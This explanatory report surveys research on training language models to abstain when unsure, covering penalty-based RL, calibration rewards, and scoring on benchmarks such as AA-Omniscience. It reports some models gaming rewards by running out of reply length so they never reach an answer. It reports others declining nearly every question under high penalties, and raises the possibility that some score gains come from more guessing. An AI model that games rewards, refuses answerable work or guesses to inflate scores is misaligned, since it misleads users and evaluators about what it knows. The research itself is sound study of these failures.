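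This is good evidence of selective refusal, but it relies on a sibling model's failures, so it can't rule out general difficulty as the explanation.

### Easy puzzles and hard puzzles

The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which it had to work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. About two-thirds of the puzzles were easy, and the rest were hard, with more complicated "if" statements. The researchers did not give the model these difficulty labels.

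Models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. The model trained without a penalty (λ = 0) answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong, while the λ = 1 model solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got the remaining 3% wrong.

Some of this selectivity may reflect the limit on reply length rather than the model's doubt about its answers. Replies were capped at 4,096 tokens, and before training about 90% of attempts at hard puzzles hit the cap, compared with 25% for easy ones. An unfinished reply lost points, and the model had instructions to say "I don't know" if it could not finish in time. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 refusals and found that the model gave time or effort as the reason in 59% of them, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Recognizing puzzles it can't finish is useful, but a model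 that does this may still be poor at predicting whether a finished answer would be right.

If a reply that runs out of space scores the same as an explicit refusal, a model can avoid errors by never reaching an answer. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), both scored 0, and training with a penalty produced longer replies, more cut-off replies, and fewer correct submissions.

### When training gets stuck

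With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles jumped to 97% about a quarter of the way through training, then fell back to 10%. Abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle.

The λ = 10 model still earned 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, so declining everything was not the best policy at that penalty. Training with a penalty of 20 probably discourages attempts before the model is good enough to gain points from them. The break-even confidence is 95%, so a model that is still learning the puzzles loses points on most kinds of attempt. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* analyses this as a race between getting better at solving and giving up.

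A model that has almost stopped answering is also slow to start again. If all its replies to a puzzle are "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't reinforce any of them over the others. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) uses a simplified model in which learning speed is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts, so learning is about 250 times slower in the second case.

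The medical exam model trained at a penalty of 10 also abstained on almost all questions (99.6%), but this was more justified because it needed to get 91% of its answers right to break even, and no version of it got more than 87% right.

Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their small Granite model hardly ever replied "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems, so training had almost no refusals to reward, and its abstention rate ended at 0%. To fix this, they first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". With this added step, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, but it also became considerably worse at mathematics. It was right on only 57% of the problems it answered, while the version that answered everything was right on 66%.

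Jha and colleagues did not have this difficulty on multiple-choice medical questions, where abstaining was one of the listed options. In that setting, they moved the break-even point by varying the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite (2 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen-3 (4 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen-3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 39% |
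| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 10% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough. The difference between the models is still large, and it fits their accuracy before training. Granite was right on about 47% of the questions, so with a break-even point of 65%, refusing everything was better than answering everything. Qwen-3 was right on about two-thirds, so refusing everything would have given up more correct answers.

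### One model that reads the penalty

Each of these models was trained with a single penalty. A model trained to adjust to any penalty stated in the prompt would be more useful. The prompt experiments looked for this behavior in models that had not been trained for it.

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model on MATH to respond to different penalties. For each training problem, they drew the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, stated it in the prompt and used it in the reward. The trained model abstained more at higher stated penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the five separately trained models.

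The reward gives a hint as to why. If a model ignores the stated number, its average reward is

P(correct) − 3.6 × P(wrong),

because 3.6 is the average of the five penalties. Such a model can do reasonably well by learning one threshold, at about 78%. In fact, a model that the researchers trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 slightly outscored the one that read the penalty.

Adjusting to the stated penalty would also have gained the model little. The λ = 2 model scored an average of 0.65 points per problem across the five penalties without adjusting to them. Picking the best of the five models for each penalty would have scored 0.68, and a difference of 0.03 points is a weak training signal.

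Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had even less success with a similar design. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, each stated with a randomly chosen confidence threshold and the matching penalty. The model's refusal rate didn't depend on the stated threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds, and moved on to other methods after these preliminary runs.

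He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reproduced the failure and traced it at least partly to a step in GRPO, the training algorithm that Wu, Liu and colleagues used. GRPO takes a group of replies to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four replies are wrong and earn −λ, and four are "I don't know" and earn 0. The average is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2, so every wrong reply ends up as −1 and every refusal as +1, whether λ is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals together, and such groups were rare.

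He and colleagues left out the division. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so they also scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, and did this more strongly as training went on. At a threshold of 90%, for instance, rewards of +1 and −9 gradually become +0.1 and −0.9, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. The model again did not adjust to the threshold when they either put the division back or fully scaled down the rewards from the start.

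Averaged over eight benchmarks, the finished 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the stated threshold was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So a single model can learn to respond to stated stakes, though at the 90% threshold its accuracy was still below 90%. It did worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, where it could answer about 5% of the questions correctly, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

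The division can't explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues found, because they used a variant of GRPO that omits it. Training may have given their model too little incentive to read the penalty, or too little practice. Their model trained on roughly 38,000 prompts, counting repeats, while the model from He and colleagues trained on 150,000.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence accurately and let a program decide whether to submit the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

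c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of error that weather forecasters have used since 1950.

A model that states 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if it is right and 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is 60%, it earns 0.32 on average. Stating 60% would earn 0.36, the highest possible average for that answer. A model that states its real chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

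Wu, Liu and colleagues showed that the RLCR reward is exactly the average, over every threshold from 0 to 1, of a suitably scaled reward that penalizes errors. RLCR therefore trains for all penalties at once, without needing to state one in the prompt.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages, so the model often couldn't know the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

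| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the reward improved calibration much more than an instruction did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without any such analysis.

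In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, Isha Puri, who co-led the work, describes ordinary training as making models "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". The table supports this only for datasets other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA itself, ordinary training reduced the calibration error, because accuracy caught up with the model's high confidence. But AUROC fell to 0.50, so the model's stated confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

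Mohamadi and colleagues compared their own model with an RLCR model on MATH, submitting the RLCR model's answers only when its confidence reached the break-even point. The results were similar at low penalties. At a penalty of 10, both got under 3% of the problems wrong, but the RLCR model solved 43% and the λ = 10 model solved 63%. Rounding may account for some of this gap. An RLCR model trained by He and colleagues stated confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, and an answer rated at 90% just misses the break-even point of 90.9% for a penalty of 10.

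### Information the model already had

Several results suggest that training can improve refusals by getting a model to use information it already had, rather than by teaching it new facts about its limits.

In the HotpotQA experiment, the ordinarily trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the confidence that RLCR taught, so the model had a usable signal that its stated confidence didn't reflect. On the mathematics problems, word probabilities were nearly useless (0.52), and reaching 0.78 required a second trained model that read the first one's solutions.

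In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found another sign that models have information they don't use. Before any training, they asked Llama 3.1 8B each question many times and took the most common reply. As they collected more replies, correct answers and refusals both increased, and errors fell. Training with a reward that only separated right answers from everything else almost eliminated the model's refusals. Training with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model trained this way declined 84.5% of the time on questions that almost none of the compared methods could answer.

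Improvements that carry over to new subjects are harder to explain by facts learned in training. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence on mathematics problems only, then tested it on SimpleQA. It still knew only about 6% of the answers, but its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. It can't have learned from mathematics training which obscure facts it was missing. Still, some of what these models learn may be new. They get thousands of results during training, and a model could learn from them that it usually fails at a certain type of puzzle.

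None of this requires a model to use the stakes stated in a prompt. When the penalty is always 1 during training, using it doesn't increase the model's reward, and the model can learn a fixed threshold near 50%. When He and colleagues tested TruthRL with stated thresholds from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate barely changed. A model trained this way could be good at identifying the questions it would get wrong and still answer at 60% confidence when the prompt states a penalty of 100.

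## Published benchmarks: scores that charge for errors without telling the model

Some published benchmarks apply a single penalty for errors without telling the model. Their scores reflect how willing the model is to guess by default, but they can't show whether it adapts to stakes, because it doesn't know the penalty. This is one reason Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty.

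Developers can influence that default. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, stated that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. The company's SimpleQA results are consistent with a shift toward that policy. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 24% right, so even a small penalty for errors puts the newer model ahead.

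Extra caution alone does not explain these figures. If o4-mini had declined another 51 of every 100 questions at random, it would have kept only about 12 of its right answers, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about that many and still got 22 right. To get 22 right while declining at random, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have to be able to answer 46% of the questions, nearly twice o4-mini's share. So it probably declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, but it may also have known more than o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues took these rates from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's published document about the model. Their summary gives neither the prompt nor the model's accuracy when it had to answer everything, so we can't tell from these rates how much each explanation contributed.

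### How AA-Omniscience marks an answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has applied a hidden penalty to much newer models. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of short factual questions on 42 topics, such as taxation, public policy and Python libraries. In one question, the model must name the type of JavaScript error that results from using the delete operator on "super.prop". In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the GPT-5-based agent they built to write the questions from authoritative sources and remove ambiguous or easy ones. The models must answer from memory, without search tools.

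A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 0. The net score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions, so it can range from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis justifies the penalty in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by arguing that a model should never make up a fact, but that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might fail.

Another language model marks the answers. It can also mark an answer as partly right, such as "25" when the correct figure is 24.8, and such answers earn 0. If a model states that it doesn't know but names two possible answers, the reply counts as declining, even if one of them is right.

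The prompt instructs the model to be clear if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". That is true at any penalty above zero, so it fits a break-even confidence of 5% as well as one of 95%. The prompt doesn't give the actual break-even point, which is 50%. Jackson and colleagues describe it as an instruction to answer only if confident, but it doesn't mention confidence, so each model has to use its own threshold for what counts as "knowing" something.

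Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for an error. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The scores were low partly because the researchers chose questions that were hard for current models, so a model that usually answered was likely to be wrong more often than right.

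### Late-2026 results under other penalties

Version 1.1 of the benchmark launched in October 2026 with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, then added new ones. Scores are therefore not comparable with those from the original version.

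Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54, followed by two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. (Its results include some answers from other Claude models, which take over when a safety filter flags a question.)

The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right:

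hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The lowest rates belonged to Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, and Carbon, at 11%. The three measures are linked, because

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy),

with the accuracy in percent and the hallucination rate as a fraction. Any two of them give the third. Carbon must have been right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on fewer than 5%, while Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on about 22%. From these shares one can calculate what the same answers would have scored under other penalties.

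| Penalty (λ) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | A model that declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 0 |

Fable 5.1 leads Carbon by nine points on accuracy alone. The two are almost level at a penalty of 0.5, which Jackson and colleagues suggested for a future version, and Carbon is far ahead at a penalty of 3. Carbon's first place therefore depends on deducting a full point for each error.

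The last row of the table would poorly predict the results of a test that told models the penalty was 3. Fable 5.1 might decline many more questions if its prompt stated the penalty, or it might ignore the number, as many models did in the question-answering experiments. Carbon already behaves like a model with a high threshold, so it can lead at a penalty of 3 without responding to stakes.

Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious. It had the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score was not among the top three, which is possible only if it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered about half of the questions or more. It may have been able to answer some of these, and with a penalty of 1 per error, each missed right answer lowers the net score as much as an error does.

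### A higher hallucination rate with fewer wrong answers

The hallucination rate differs from the share of answers that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. Four results from the original version of the benchmark show the difference. The shares of wrong answers and the net scores follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis reported, with small rounding errors.

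| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%, while the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 24%. The rate's denominator includes only questions the model didn't answer correctly. When a model correctly answers a question it used to decline, that question drops out of the denominator, so the rate rises even if the number of errors stays the same. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

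At the other extreme, a model can get a very low rate by hardly ever answering. In later results for the original version, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have answered at most 1% of the questions wrongly and, given its size, probably did so by declining nearly all of them.

The company nevertheless uses the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests that ranks models overall. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of the index's 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would get all 5 hallucination points.

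This combination creates a second hidden penalty, which varies with the model's own record. Suppose a model gets 68 out of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, as Fable 5.1 did in version 1.1, and declines the other 10. If it then correctly answered one of those 10, its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which would subtract 0.11. The index would fall slightly even though the answer was right, so under this rule no level of confidence would justify answering. For a model that had so far declined every question, the same weights amount to a penalty of only 0.5, so no prompt could give a single penalty that is correct for all models.

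### More knowledge or more guessing?

Two versions of a model can have the same net score with different numbers of right and wrong answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score stayed level. Per 1,000 questions, the newer model gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones.

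The company says that higher accuracy and more frequent guessing cancelled out. The figures would be the same if Fable 5.1 knew nothing new but answered 36 more questions per 1,000, with an even chance of being right on each. In that case, the highest accuracy the company had measured up to then would be partly due to a lower threshold for answering. Requiring both models to answer every question would help to decide between these explanations.

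Google's models changed in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 in its first test, with accuracy 14 points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader in accuracy. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33 according to Artificial Analysis but was no more accurate, so the 20 extra points must have come from fewer wrong answers. That helps anyone who relies on the answers, but it doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had better information about its own limits or had learned to act on information that Gemini 3 Pro already had.

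Rankings may also depend on how the prompt is worded. AA-Omniscience gives every model the same instruction, but some models may react to it more strongly than others. Adding a single line about how to reply made Moon's small models decline far more questions. If only some of the models in a ranking are that sensitive, rewording the prompt could change their order. Jackson and colleagues found that scores barely moved when they ran the test ten times on a sample of models, but they used the same prompt each time, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of wording.

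### How a model divides its doubt

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, raises a different objection to both stated and hidden penalties. A flat penalty depends only on the answer a model gives, not on how the model spread the remaining probability between wrong answers and "I don't know". Burns imagines two models given a multiple-choice question with four options, of which C is correct.

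| | C (right) | A, B and D (wrong) | "I don't know" | Distributional Correctness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 59% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Model 2 | 40% | 21% | 39% | +0.12 |

In both models, C is the most probable single response. If each gives its most probable response, both earn full marks at any penalty, although the second was close to abstaining and the first was not. To separate them, Burns proposes the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS):

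DCS = [P(right) − P(wrong)] × [1 − P("I don't know")].

The first model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or −0.19, and the second scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or +0.12. The score runs from −1, for complete confidence in a wrong answer, to +1, for complete confidence in the right one. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0. Researchers can also give P(wrong) a larger weight. A weight of 3 raises the break-even confidence to 75%, as a flat penalty of 3 does.

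The objection is much weaker if a model samples its responses according to these probabilities instead of always giving the most probable one. Over many samples, a flat penalty of 1 would give the first model an average score of −0.19 and the second +0.19. Ordinary marking would then also separate the two models, if the researchers asked each question often enough.

DCS is also better suited to measuring models than to training them. Suppose a model's best answer has a chance b of being right, and the model puts a probability k on "I don't know" and the rest on that answer. Its expected score is

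(2b − 1) × (1 − k)².

If b is above 50%, this is highest when k is 0, and if b is below 50%, it is highest when k is 1. At a 60% chance of being right, full commitment to the answer scores 0.20 on average, while an even split between the answer and "I don't know" scores 0.05. A model that maximized its DCS would therefore commit fully to either answering or abstaining, and it would switch at the same 50% threshold as under a flat penalty of 1. Burns does not present DCS as a way to draw out accurate probabilities, but this result means that DCS wouldn't reward the split that gives the second model its better score.

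Burns tried the score on 12 existing benchmarks with six small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model reached only 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, where its accuracy was 68%. Burns interprets the negative scores as a strong tendency to hallucinate. But a model that knows nothing about a question and spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.5, so a low DCS reflects both ignorance and reluctance to abstain, much as a low net score does.

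The calculation requires the model's probability for every option, including "I don't know". Burns could read these probabilities directly because the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Someone who sees only a model's replies would have to estimate them by asking each question many times. This is harder for open-ended questions like those in AA-Omniscience, since they have no fixed list of wrong answers.
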